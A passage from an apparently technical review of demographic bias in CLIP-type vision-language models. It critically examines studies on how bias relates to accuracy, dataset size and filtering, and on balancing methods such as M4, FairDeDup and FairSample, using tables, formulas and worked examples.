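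Real cases are less extreme. Gustafson and colleagues tested a person detector, a different kind of model, on lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people with various types of hair. Its average recall was 6.6 points higher for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people among those who were bald, but half a point lower among those with straight hair. Berg and colleagues did not test combinations of gender and race, but they expect that combinations such as age and gender may show much larger bias than either attribute alone.

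Crossing attributes shrinks the groups quickly. PHASE has 13,651 people labeled White and male but only 823 labeled Black and female, and adding age would divide those 823 further. With so few pictures, chance alone can produce sizeable gaps, and the more groups a tester compares, the more likely at least one will look badly treated by accident.

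## Whether better alignment scores go with less bias

The retrieval and accuracy scores that developers publish don't indicate how biased a model is. Across many models, better-aligned ones are less biased in some comparisons and more biased in others, depending on the training data, the kind of query and the measure of bias. A buyer therefore still needs a full test of score parity, which takes group labels, many queries and more than one set of photographs.

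### Nine models on the same faces

Berg and colleagues compared nine models' gender bias on FairFace with their ImageNet accuracy and Recall@5 on Flickr photographs. In the encoder names below, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder divides a picture into. SSL (self-supervised learning) marks models that also learned from pictures without captions.

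| Training data | Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Recall@5 | Gender MaxSkew@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 83.7% | 0.197 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 62.7% | 83.6% | 0.185 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 86.1% | 0.233 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 74.1% | 87.4% | 0.202 |
| YFCC, 15 million pairs | ViT-B/16 | 35.6% | 60.1% | 0.259 |
| | ViT-B/16, SSL | 40.8% | 68.7% | 0.231 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 39.0% | 61.6% | 0.255 |
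| | ViT-L/14, SSL | 46.7% | 69.3% | 0.206 |
| Captioned images and video, 5.6 million | FiT-B/16 | 42.8% | 76.3% | 0.292 |

Across all nine models, higher ImageNet accuracy goes with lower skew (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation is +0.39 within the OpenAI group and −0.96 within the YFCC group. Four models are too few for either figure to be reliable, but the difference in sign suggests that the overall trend may not hold when choosing between two similar models.

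For example, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is 5.4 points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but skew rises from 0.185 to 0.233. In a balanced collection, this means the larger gender's share of the top thousand results rises from roughly 60% to 63%. Skew then falls to 0.202 at ViT-L/14. The SSL version of ViT-L/14 has almost the same skew, 0.206, but its accuracy is only 46.7%.

Berg and colleagues concluded that more pretraining data reduces bias and that there is little trade-off between quality and bias. Their evidence for the effect of data is weak, because the three datasets differ in their sources and captions as well as their size. Their evidence on the trade-off is better. Adding self-supervised learning to the YFCC ViT-L/14, with the same training pictures, raised its accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered its skew, a measure of bias, from 0.255 to 0.206.

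Even this ordering might change with other photographs, since the skew of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was close to chance on UTKFace.

### 131 models and 26 association tests

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about data in a much larger comparison, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They examined 131 CLIP-type models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes.

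Every test compares how close two targets are to pleasant and unpleasant items. The pairs of targets are flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The targets and the items can each be pictures or text, so each comparison has four versions. A positive effect size means that the model makes the same association people usually do, with flowers, instruments, European Americans, women and young people closer to the pleasant items.

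To find out what predicts the effect size $d$, they fitted a regression of this form:

$$d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_{\text{architecture}}+\beta_{\text{dataset}}+\beta_2\log(\text{dataset size})+\text{group terms}+\text{error}$$

The group terms let the baseline and the effects of both sizes differ between kinds of test. Each dataset coefficient is a comparison with CC12M, a dataset of 12 million pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a neutral token. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M for this comparison because they expected it to produce the least bias.

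The training dataset was the main predictor. The coefficient was 0.608 for DFN, a family of datasets that a neural network selected from the web for quality. It was between 0.31 and 0.40 for seven other families, including LAION (0.333) and OpenAI's original data (0.351). No architecture had a significant effect, and neither did the number of parameters.

They also report no significant effect of dataset size, but they used a strict cut-off of 0.01. The p-value was 0.037, which would be significant at the more common cut-off of 0.05. The coefficient was positive (0.062), so if anything, more data went with slightly more bias, the opposite of what Berg and colleagues concluded.

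Ghate and colleagues infer that filtering data for quality tends to increase bias. The high DFN coefficient supports this, although its 95% confidence interval (0.380 to 0.835) overlaps those of the other datasets. DataComp fits the claim less well, because it is filtered from a larger pool called CommonPool but has a slightly lower coefficient (0.360 against 0.399). That comparison is also imperfect, since Ghate and colleagues count some versions of CommonPool as filtered too.

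A bigger difficulty is that the effect sizes the regression predicts don't all measure demographic bias. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A model gets a higher effect size on these by learning that flowers are pleasant and weapons are not, which few people would call a fault. CC12M is small, so models trained on it may simply have learned every kind of association less well.

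The regression also uses signed effect sizes. On the age tests the average was 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.743, so many models strongly favoured the young and many the old. A model that strongly favours the old therefore counts as less biased than one that treats both groups alike. The coefficients measure how closely a model follows common human associations rather than how far it departs from parity.

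#### The correlations with performance

Ghate and colleagues then correlated the effect sizes with performance on VTAB+, a suite of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The table lists the correlations they report as significant, with a dash for the rest.

| Targets | Pictures with pictures | Text with text | Pictures as targets, text as attributes | Text as targets, pictures as attributes |
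|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| Gender | – | −0.27 | −0.51 | – |
| Age | – | – | – | – |

In their abstract, they report that bias is often significantly correlated with performance, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, and suggest that models optimised for performance learn to amplify representational biases. The table doesn't support this for bias against people. Eight of the nine positive correlations don't involve people. The ninth, for race, accounts for about 12% of the variance and comes from comparing images with other images, not with text. Both significant gender correlations are negative and fall outside the range given in the abstract.

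In the version closest to a neutral query, which uses pictures as targets and text as attributes, better models showed no significant change on race or age. On gender, they associated men more closely with pleasant words, relative to women. This shift could be towards parity or past it, because a correlation doesn't show where the models started. The average gender effect across all versions was 0.36 in women's favour, so a modest shift towards men would narrow the gap.

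The 131 models are also not fully independent, since many share a training dataset and an architecture. Ordinary significance tests assume independence, so the weaker correlations deserve particular caution.

### When the picture contains the answer

Better alignment helps more with queries that the picture can settle. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, had 194 models label celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. In these portraits, hair colour correlates with gender, and models typically do worst on blond men. They divided the portraits into four groups by hair colour and gender, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group.

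Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on their worst group (a rank correlation of 0.68). Models trained on DFN-5B did best, averaging 86.2%, although the DFN family had the highest association scores in the regression by Ghate and colleagues.

These results are compatible because hair colour is visible, so a model that recognises what is in a picture more accurately has less need to infer hair colour from gender. That accuracy doesn't help with "a trustworthy person", because a picture doesn't show whether someone is trustworthy.

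Worst-group accuracy also rises with overall accuracy. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time in all four groups, and another is right 95% of the time in three groups and 80% in the fourth. The second model has the better worst-group accuracy, despite a 15-point gap between groups. Some of the correlation with ImageNet therefore reflects overall accuracy rather than equal treatment.

A larger encoder does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy either. In 26 comparisons where only the encoder's size differed, the larger encoder scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet on average, but its worst-group accuracy on the portraits was 0.6 points lower on average and was lower in 16 of the 26. On a harder test that uses cars in misleading surroundings instead of people, the correlation between ImageNet and worst-group accuracy dropped to 0.27.

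### From 400 million to 2 billion pairs

Several public models come in two versions with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and one on the larger LAION-2B, so they can be compared to study the effect of dataset size. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) audited both and concluded that racist classification, particularly of Black men, gets worse as the dataset grows.

A later study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found that this depends on the model. It used portraits of 597 people who had self-reported their race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so the pictures showed little beyond the face. The models chose between "human being" and the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP, such as "animal", "thief" and "criminal".

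Moving to LAION-2B raised the probability of "criminal" in the large ViT-L models by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered the probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. Part of the rise in the large models was general, since the average increase across all portraits was 37.5%. The racial gap was large at either scale. With ViT-B/16 on the smaller dataset, the figure for "criminal" was 66% for Black, 52% for Latino, 37% for white and 24% for Asian faces.

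The 14 models provide less evidence about scale than their number suggests. Only three of the architectures have versions trained on both datasets, and several of the 14 are snapshots of one training run an epoch apart. The increase for large models comes from a single architecture, ViT-L/14. The two datasets also differ in filtering as well as size. LAION's curators built the smaller one from image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored above 0.3, and lowered that threshold to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues warn that choosing other labels, another sentence template or a synonym for "human being" could easily reverse the results.

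In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared LAION models trained on 400 million and 2 billion pairs. They tested two encoder sizes on two image collections, with three kinds of label for gender and three for race, which makes 24 comparisons. With the larger dataset, bias rose in 14 of them and fell in 10, although they write that every bias measure got worse. Girrbach and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim that the larger dataset doubles gender skew. For the smaller encoder on FairFace, gender skew on crime labels did more than double, from 0.45 to 1.07, but skew on words about warmth fell from 0.50 to 0.34.

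Al Sahili and colleagues also say that the most accurate model they tested, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, put the most people into crime categories and had the largest racial skew, but their FairFace figures contradict this. That model gave crime labels to 3% of the portraits, the joint lowest rate. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave them to 13% and had a larger racial skew on crime (5.28 against 4.02).

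Their skew measure can make a model that seldom uses a harmful label look worse than one that uses it often. It is the relative difference between two groups' rates, so rates of 1% and 5% give a skew of 4, while rates of 10% and 20% give a skew of 1. For this reason, they also report how often each label occurs, which is good practice.

The source of the training data made a large difference in their tests. OpenAI's and LAION's ViT-L/14 models were each trained on 400 million pairs, yet on FairFace, gender skew on crime labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's model and 2.18 for LAION's. On the other collection, it was 0.20 for OpenAI's model and 3.10 for LAION's. These results are consistent with Ghate and colleagues' view that the choice of dataset matters more than its size.

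One result suggests that scale may have a particular effect on neutral queries. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared CLIP models' judgements of faces with people's first impressions, and found that human-like impressions of unobservable traits, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset. A plausible reason is that captions link such traits to faces only weakly, so a model needs many examples to learn the pattern. The finding concerns agreement with human impressions, not gaps between groups, but a model that hasn't learned to associate certain faces with trustworthiness has less basis for scoring groups differently on that trait.

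Newer models need their own tests too. Google's published representation-bias figure for SigLIP 2 provides little evidence about how the model handles neutral queries. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited SigLIP 2 and three other multilingual models across ten languages. Their results went against the intuition that training on many languages reduces bias.

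### When the similarity score grades captions

Sometimes the alignment score is itself used to measure quality. CLIPScore, for example, is the cosine similarity between an image and its caption, multiplied by 2.5. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIPScore is equally accurate for captions about men and women.

One study used 92,049 pictures of men and women, each showing a concept such as a profession, activity or object. Each picture had two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". The study measured how often CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption, separately for pictures of men and of women. The two rates differed significantly for 54.86% of the concepts, when chance alone would produce about 5%. CLIPScore more often gave the correct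 caption the higher score for women with "washing" and "necklace", and for men with "miner" and "basketball". In one example the wrong caption scored 0.75 and the correct one 0.72, a gap that corresponds to a difference of only 0.012 in cosine similarity.

Older metrics that count words shared with a human-written reference showed no bias on this test because the reference always contained the correct gender. Qiu and colleagues propose adding one of these metrics, CIDEr, to CLIPScore, and the sum showed no bias either, for the same reason. This remedy works only where someone has written reference captions, and CLIPScore is attractive mainly because it doesn't need them.

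They also found that training the captioning model FIBER with CLIPScore as the reward improved measured alignment but slightly increased gender errors. On their own pictures, its CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, while the share of captions with the wrong gender rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. On COCO, the score rose from 75.4 to 77.6 and the error rate from 1.4% to 1.6%, though the increase in errors was not statistically significant.

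CLIPScore can also stay almost the same when a model improves. Qiu and colleagues compared a biased and a debiased version of FIBER on COCO. CLIPScore was 76.3 for the biased version and 76.2 for the debiased one, while CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same insensitivity in six other captioning models when it varied the worked examples in their prompts. Gender bias in the captions changed substantially, but CLIPScore, which averaged between 25 and 35, never changed by more than 0.67. One likely reason is that a caption's gendered word contributes little to its score. Averaging over a whole collection then hides errors that fall mainly on one group.

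### When the similarity score selects the training data

Developers also use similarity scores to choose which pictures later models learn from. Captions from the web are often useless. *DataComp*, a 2023 project on building training sets, gives the example of a picture of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". It therefore tested filters that score every pair with an existing CLIP model and discard pairs that score below a threshold, a method much like the one LAION's curators had used.

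In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined whom such a filter leaves out. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest scores. To study gender, they ran face-recognition software on a sample of 100,000 images and analysed about 11,000 that showed a single face. Pictures of people the software labelled male passed the filter more often, by 3.8 percentage points. Their share of the single-face images rose from about 59% before filtering to 62% after.

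Among young people, pictures labelled female were more likely to pass, but above the age of 20, pictures labelled male were. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, so their share of the data rose from 35.5% to roughly 57%.

Hong and colleagues call the overall pattern exclusion amplification: the filter removes more data from groups that were already scarce. Their results on race don't fit this well. Pictures classed as showing Black people passed most often, followed by those of Latino, white and Asian people, although pictures of white people made up about two-thirds of the total before filtering. Software inferred all these labels, the racial ones from CLIP's own vectors. The differences may also partly reflect how carefully people write captions on different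 websites, so they don't prove that the filter responds to a person's group.

In the ideal model, a filter affects score gaps by changing associations, not the numbers of men and women. Hong and colleagues found that captions with words such as "technology" and "career" passed filtering more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women.

Suppose 1% of men's portraits and 1% of women's have the caption "engineer", so the word and gender are not associated in the data. A filter using an older model's scores then keeps 35% of the male engineers, 25% of the female engineers and 30% of all other portraits (these rates are invented). In the filtered data, 1.17% of the men's portraits and 0.83% of the women's have the caption. If a portrait reveals only gender, the ideal model's logit for the caption is $\ln(1.17/0.83)$, or about 0.34, higher for men's portraits than for women's.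 At a temperature of 0.01, that is a difference of 0.0034 in cosine similarity, all of it due to the older model's scores. Hong and colleagues audited only the filtering step and did not train models on the filtered data, so it is unknown how much of a real model's bias arises this way.

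## Changing the training data

If score gaps come largely from how often captions link a word with a group, a direct fix is to change the training pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this by training more than 150 CLIP models on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same web data. Balancing reduced both kinds of bias they measured but removed neither, and they concluded that balancing alone is not enough.

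### Two kinds of imbalance

For each image-text pair, let $s_k$ be 1 if the pair involves someone from group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_r$ do the same for a label $r$, such as an occupation. The representation bias and association bias of a dataset are then

$$\text{RB}=\max_k\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\big|,\qquad \text{AB}=\max_{k,r}\big|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

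where $\pi_k$ is the desired share of group $k$. If 80% of the people in a dataset are men and the target is 50%, the representation bias is 0.3. If 1.6% of women's pictures and 0.4% of men's have the label "nurse", the association bias is at least 0.012.

A model's biases have the same form, with the model's probabilities in place of the recorded labels:

$$\text{RB}_f=\max_k\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\big|,\qquad \text{AB}_f=\max_{k,r}\big|\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

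Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability the model gives group $k$ for picture $x$, and $f_r(x)$ is the probability it gives label $r$. Of the two biases, association bias is closer to score parity, because it compares a text's scores on pictures of different groups.

### How M4 decides which pairs to keep

Their algorithm, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair with that probability. The weights have to meet two conditions, for every group $k$ and label $r$:

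$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

When both tolerances are zero, the first condition gives each group its target share. The second then makes the covariance between group and label zero. Since both are yes-or-no variables, they are therefore independent.

Suppose a dataset has 500 portraits of women, 80 of them labelled "nurse", and 500 of men, 20 of them labelled "nurse". To equalise the number of nurses, M4 can keep 20 of the 80 female nurses. That leaves 440 women and 500 men, so it also has to drop 60 of the 480 men who are not nurses. Each gender then has 440 portraits, including 20 of nurses, and no choice of weights can keep more than these 880 pairs.

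Real data have many groups and labels, and the conditions may conflict. M4 therefore penalizes violations of the conditions, and otherwise keeps the weights as close as possible to one common rate. In the experiments that rate was 90%, the highest at which the conditions could still hold. The algorithm updates its settings one pair at a time, so it can run on billions of pairs.

The tolerance $\epsilon_D$ matters more for rare labels. If an occupation appears in one pair in 1,000 and all of those pairs show a woman, the expression in the second condition is 0.0005 for a target of one half. A tolerance of that size would leave the occupation entirely female. The ideal score gap depends on the ratio of the two groups' rates, so a small difference in this formula can still produce a large gap.

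M4 also needs a group label and an occupation label for every image-text pair. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labeled the images with a classifier and the captions by matching word patterns, and they kept the two sets of labels separate. Merging them can hide an imbalance. Suppose two of four women's pictures show a nurse's uniform and none of four men's do, but two of the men's captions mention nursing. If a pair is labeled "nurse" when either its image or its caption suggests it, half the women and half the men are nurses, and the data look balanced. The image encoder would still be trained on pictures in which only women wear the uniform.

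### What the models learned, and when

The researchers trained each model on 1 billion examples from the English part of WebLI, Google's collection of web images and captions. To measure how quickly a model learns or loses a bias, they split training into two stages, with balanced data in one and the original data in the other. The first stage made up 0%, 10% or 90% of the training. They balanced only perceived gender, against a list of occupations.

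Representation bias was measured as the average probability of "man" minus that of "woman" on 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Balancing the data reduced this bias, but adding more training examples had little effect. The data used last in training had by far the most influence. The bias fell sharply even when balanced data made up only the final 10% of training, and it returned when the original data came last.

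Association bias, however, got worse with longer training on the original data, probably because the model had more time to learn the associations in the captions. Balancing the data reduced this bias, but only in proportion to how long the model trained on the balanced data. Whether that data came first or last made little difference.

A possible reason is that a general preference for "man" over "woman" is a single shift affecting almost every picture, so a short period of training can reverse it. Links between gender and dozens of occupations are separate patterns, and each occupation appears in only a small share of the pairs. Whatever the reason, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues advise training on balanced data from the start.

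The researchers checked whether the models could still recognize gender by having them label faces and people as "man" or "woman". They found no significant difference between models trained on balanced and unbalanced data.

### Pilots, cockpits and machines

Balancing gender against "pilot" removes the direct correlation between them, but an indirect one can survive. Cockpits look like machinery, and elsewhere in the data machinery may appear more often with men than with women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call a feature like this a proxy. The invented numbers below show the effect in data where the pilots are already balanced.

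| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Portraits with machinery, including cockpits | 2,000 | 500 |
| Portraits with the caption "pilot", all in cockpits | 40 | 40 |

A model could ignore gender and respond only to machinery. Of the 2,500 pictures with machinery, 80 have the caption "pilot", so the model would give that caption a probability of 3.2% for each of the 2,500 and zero for every other picture. The average probability would be 1.28% across all portraits of men and 0.32% across all portraits of women. It would be four times as high for men even though the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots.

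A model that also uses gender can match captions more accurately. It gives "pilot" a probability of 2% for a man beside machinery and 8% for a woman beside machinery, so the average is 0.8% for both groups. By the formula above, the model has no association bias, but only because it gives women a higher probability than men in otherwise similar pictures. It still fails score parity because the two groups' scores have different distributions.

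If M4 also removes the correlation between gender and machinery, so that machinery appears beside the same share of men as of women, both models treat the groups alike. Cropped faces show no machinery, so the indirect link would have to come from the vectors. The text "pilot" might end up near "machine" because both match pictures of cockpits, and "machine" might end up near pictures of men.

To find proxies, the researchers used a large language model to list 42 items that might link gender with occupations, including "computer", "briefcase" and "machine". Removing the correlations between these items and gender further reduced representation bias, especially in models with longer vectors and more training. But association bias was higher than when they balanced only gender and occupation.

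Their main explanation is that the extra conditions compete with the original ones when no set of weights can satisfy them all. Another problem is that no one can list every proxy in a billion web pictures. According to their causal analysis, balancing an incomplete list is not guaranteed to weaken the indirect link and can even strengthen it, for instance if the omitted proxies had been offsetting the listed ones.

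### The effect on accuracy

Balancing tended to improve classification and worsen retrieval, and both effects were statistically significant. M4 can correct a gender imbalance only by dropping image-text pairs that involve people, and an object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. This helps classification on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of people, because the model sees more of everything else, but it hurts retrieval on COCO, where about 40% of images have captions that mention people.

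The researchers confirmed this by removing pairs with people at random, without balancing the data, and found the same pattern. The loss in retrieval therefore comes from discarding pictures of people, and other ways of balancing might avoid it. In one trial, they kept the pairs and replaced words such as "female" with "person", which had less effect on accuracy. They left further study of this method to later work. Replacing these words might make it harder for a model to tell "mother" from "father", since fewer captions would name a gender.

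The loss disappeared with a newer model and cleaner data. Two SigLIP models each trained on 10 billion examples, from data that excluded pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. One model used data that M4 had balanced, including the proxies.

| | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias on FairFace | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| Association bias on UTKFace | 38.2% | 33.7% |
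| Association bias on MIAP | 28.4% | 20.5% |
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO image-to-text Recall@5 | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO text-to-image Recall@5 | 73.4% | 73.7% |

The bias figures here come from a different test, in which the model is given a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and picks the one that better fits an occupation. The bias is the difference between how often it picks the man and how often it picks the woman, for the occupation where this difference is largest. This is a good test for score parity because identical score distributions would give a difference of zero. On FairFace, balancing reduced the rate at which the model picked the favoured gender from about 69% to 65%, which is an improvement but leaves most of the bias.

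The accuracy gains are small, and some could be due to chance because there is only one model of each kind. The result shows that balancing need not reduce accuracy, but the reason is unclear because the loss function, the filter and the length of training all differed from the earlier CLIP runs. Ghate and colleagues link quality filtering to stronger associations, so the filter may also increase bias.

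These experiments do not test the queries Berg and colleagues had in mind. M4 balanced occupations, and character words such as "trustworthy" were neither on the list nor in the tests. A developer could add such words to the conditions, but web image captions may seldom contain them, which would make the problem with tolerances worse.

### SigLIP 2

Google applied the same filtering techniques to the training data for SigLIP 2 to reduce both kinds of bias. The fivefold fall in representation bias reported earlier was for one model size, L/16. Tschannen and colleagues found a similar fall, from 33.3% to 7.4%, in a model with 400 million parameters, but in the smaller B/16 the bias fell only from 35.6% to 19.4%.

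They attribute the difference to size, in agreement with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that only the B models went through a final round of training in which a larger model helped select the examples. If representation bias depends largely on the last data a model sees, that selection may have undone some of the balancing.

SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in its training objectives and its mix of languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing. The languages alone probably don't explain the improvement, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP had a representation bias of 37.3%. Balancing is the most plausible cause, especially since the controlled experiments showed the same effect.

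The filtering was meant to reduce association bias, but there is no evidence that it did, because Tschannen and colleagues report no measurements of that bias. They do report accuracy on household objects photographed in homes with different incomes. In the L/16 model, the largest accuracy gap between income levels fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. There is no reason to expect balancing the data by gender to change that gap.

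### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Developers also often discard data to save computing time. Web collections contain many near-identical pictures, and a method called SemDeDup can halve LAION-400M with little loss of model accuracy. It sorts the pictures into clusters by their CLIP vectors, finds groups of near-duplicates within each cluster, and keeps only the picture in each group that is farthest from the cluster's centre.

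SemDeDup works almost as well when it keeps a random picture from each group of duplicates, so the choice of picture can serve another purpose. For *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues wrote descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Their algorithm tracks how well, on average, the pictures kept so far in a cluster match each description. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the picture that best matches the description with the lowest average.

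Working cluster by cluster stops the algorithm from making up for too few female doctors with extra female nurses. Clusters often correspond to topics, so balancing within them can change associations as well as overall numbers. But if male and female dancers are in separate clusters, the algorithm can do little to balance them.

Slyman and colleagues trained a CLIP model on each version of LAION-400M:

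| | Full data | SemDeDup, half the data | FairDeDup, half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5 accuracy | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| COCO Recall@5 | 63.3% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
| Gender MaxSkew@1000 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race MaxSkew@1000 | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age MaxSkew@1000 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

The skew figures come from FairFace, with each group's share of the collection as the target, so perfect score parity would give values near zero. For gender, ordinary deduplication increased the skew and FairDeDup returned it to its original level. For race, FairDeDup reduced the skew below that of the full data, but for age it made the skew worse. FairDeDup is therefore a better way to deduplicate for gender and race, but it does not reduce bias for every attribute.

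The effect on the data may be small too. When Slyman and colleagues deduplicated the FACET photographs, the share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup also uses CLIP's scores to assign people to groups, so it may favour pictures that fit the stereotype CLIP has learned for a group over less typical ones.

### Balancing the mismatched pairs

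Contrastive training also depends on the mismatched pairs, or negatives. Wang and colleagues changed how negatives are chosen for SCAN, the older search model they trained on COCO and Flickr30K. For each gender-neutral caption, their method, FairSample, draws negative images of men and women with equal probability, although the data contain more images of men. This rule alone lowered recall too much, so they gave it a weight of 0.4 and the usual rule a weight of 0.6.

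On 1,000-image COCO tests, Bias@10 fell from 0.251 to 0.235 and Recall@10 barely changed (91.0% to 90.9%). On Flickr30K, Bias@10 fell modestly, from 0.396 to 0.354, but Recall@1 dropped sharply, from 41.4% to 35.8%.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this would help CLIP. In the earlier dataset, where men made up 70% of all portraits and 70% of those captioned "a smart person", the ideal model had no score gap only because the negatives had the same mix as the data. If half the negatives show women, dividing each group's share of the captioned portraits by its share of the negatives gives 0.7/0.5 for men and 0.3/0.5 for women, a logit gap of $\ln(7/3)=0.85$ in favour of men.

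The surplus of men among the negatives offsets the surplus of men among the true pairs, and FairSample removes that offset. SCAN uses a different loss, which only requires a true pair to score higher than a mismatched one by a margin. Its measured bias did fall with FairSample. Wang and colleagues did not try FairSample in CLIP's pretraining.

### Adding synthetic people

Developers can also balance a dataset by adding pictures instead of dropping them. In the nurse example, they could keep all 1,000 original portraits and generate 60 pictures of male nurses and 60 of women who are not nurses. This would avoid losing pictures of people, which hurt retrieval in the M4 experiments.

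SynthFairCLIP, a research project, combines real image-text pairs from DataComp's CommonPool with AI-generated images, and balances demographic attributes across professions, activities and settings. The project releases the data and CLIP models trained on it, but its overview gives no bias or accuracy results.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mildly encouraging. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large collection of captioned images of synthetic people, and reports that training on it made performance on face recognition and demographic questions more equal across groups. Its stated limitations also apply to CLIP. The image generators have demographic biases, and may produce less varied or less realistic images of groups that were rare in their training data.

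*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) suggests that synthetic images work best as a supplement to real ones when training disease classifiers. The study added 40,000 balanced synthetic images to real sets of different sizes. Adding them to only 500 real images made the classifier worse. With about 20,000 real images, the classifier's average performance exceeded that of one trained on all 58,499 real images alone.

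Synthetic pictures may also fail to reduce CLIP's bias on real photographs if the model can distinguish the two. In the nurse example, 16% of the real women and 4% of the real men would still have the caption. An ideal model that could detect the generator's style would learn separate associations for synthetic and real portraits, and the fourfold ratio on real photographs would not change. Actual models may not separate the two so completely, but tests of bias should still use real photographs.

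### Who can use these methods

All of these methods except fine-tuning require control over pretraining. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion examples with up to 2,048 of Google's AI chips, and even Slyman and colleagues needed 80 to 120 data-centre GPUs for each model. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training pairs, so outsiders can't rebalance them.

Most users can only choose between finished models, which may mean exchanging one bias for another. *Size ≠ Fairness* (2025) compared models of matched size and found more gender bias with OpenAI's data and more racial bias with LAION's. The gender result depends on the test, since LAION's model had far more gender skew than OpenAI's on the crime labels discussed in the previous section.

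Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on a smaller, balanced dataset. Based on the two-stage experiments, this should work well against a general preference for "man" over "woman" but much less well against the associations that skew a search for "a nurse".

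## Reducing bias after training and checking what was lost

Someone with only a finished model can still change its scores by editing the vectors, the query or the list of results. Several of these repairs cut gender skew by half or more on the queries and faces their developers targeted. They often reduce it much less on other queries and photographs, and some damage image-text alignment, so a tester has to measure both bias and alignment again after every repair.

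### Removing entries from the vectors

A similarity score is a sum of products of matching entries in an image vector and a text vector, so deleting an entry from both removes its term from every score. Wang and colleagues used this in a method called CLIP-clip. They estimated how much each entry of CLIP's image vectors reveals about gender, then deleted the 100 most revealing entries from both the image and the text vectors, leaving about 400.

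On Flickr30K, Bias@10 fell from 0.359 to 0.295, and Recall@10 fell from 93.6% to 91.3%. The average gap between men's and women's scores across 100 occupations fell from 0.011 to 0.006, although the gap widened for "doctor" and "police officer". The occupation result is the stronger evidence, because a gap in mean scores doesn't depend on how many men and women a collection contains.

Deleting 400 entries instead of 100 reduced Recall@1 on COCO from 46.1% to 11.3%. No entry encodes only gender, so each deletion also removes information about clothes, objects and settings.

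### Training two tokens against a classifier

Berg and colleagues changed the queries and left the image vectors untouched, so a search engine can keep the image vectors it has already computed. A text encoder first turns each word or word fragment into a vector, called a token. The researchers placed two extra tokens in front of every query and trained only those, with the rest of CLIP frozen. Training takes about three hours on one GPU.

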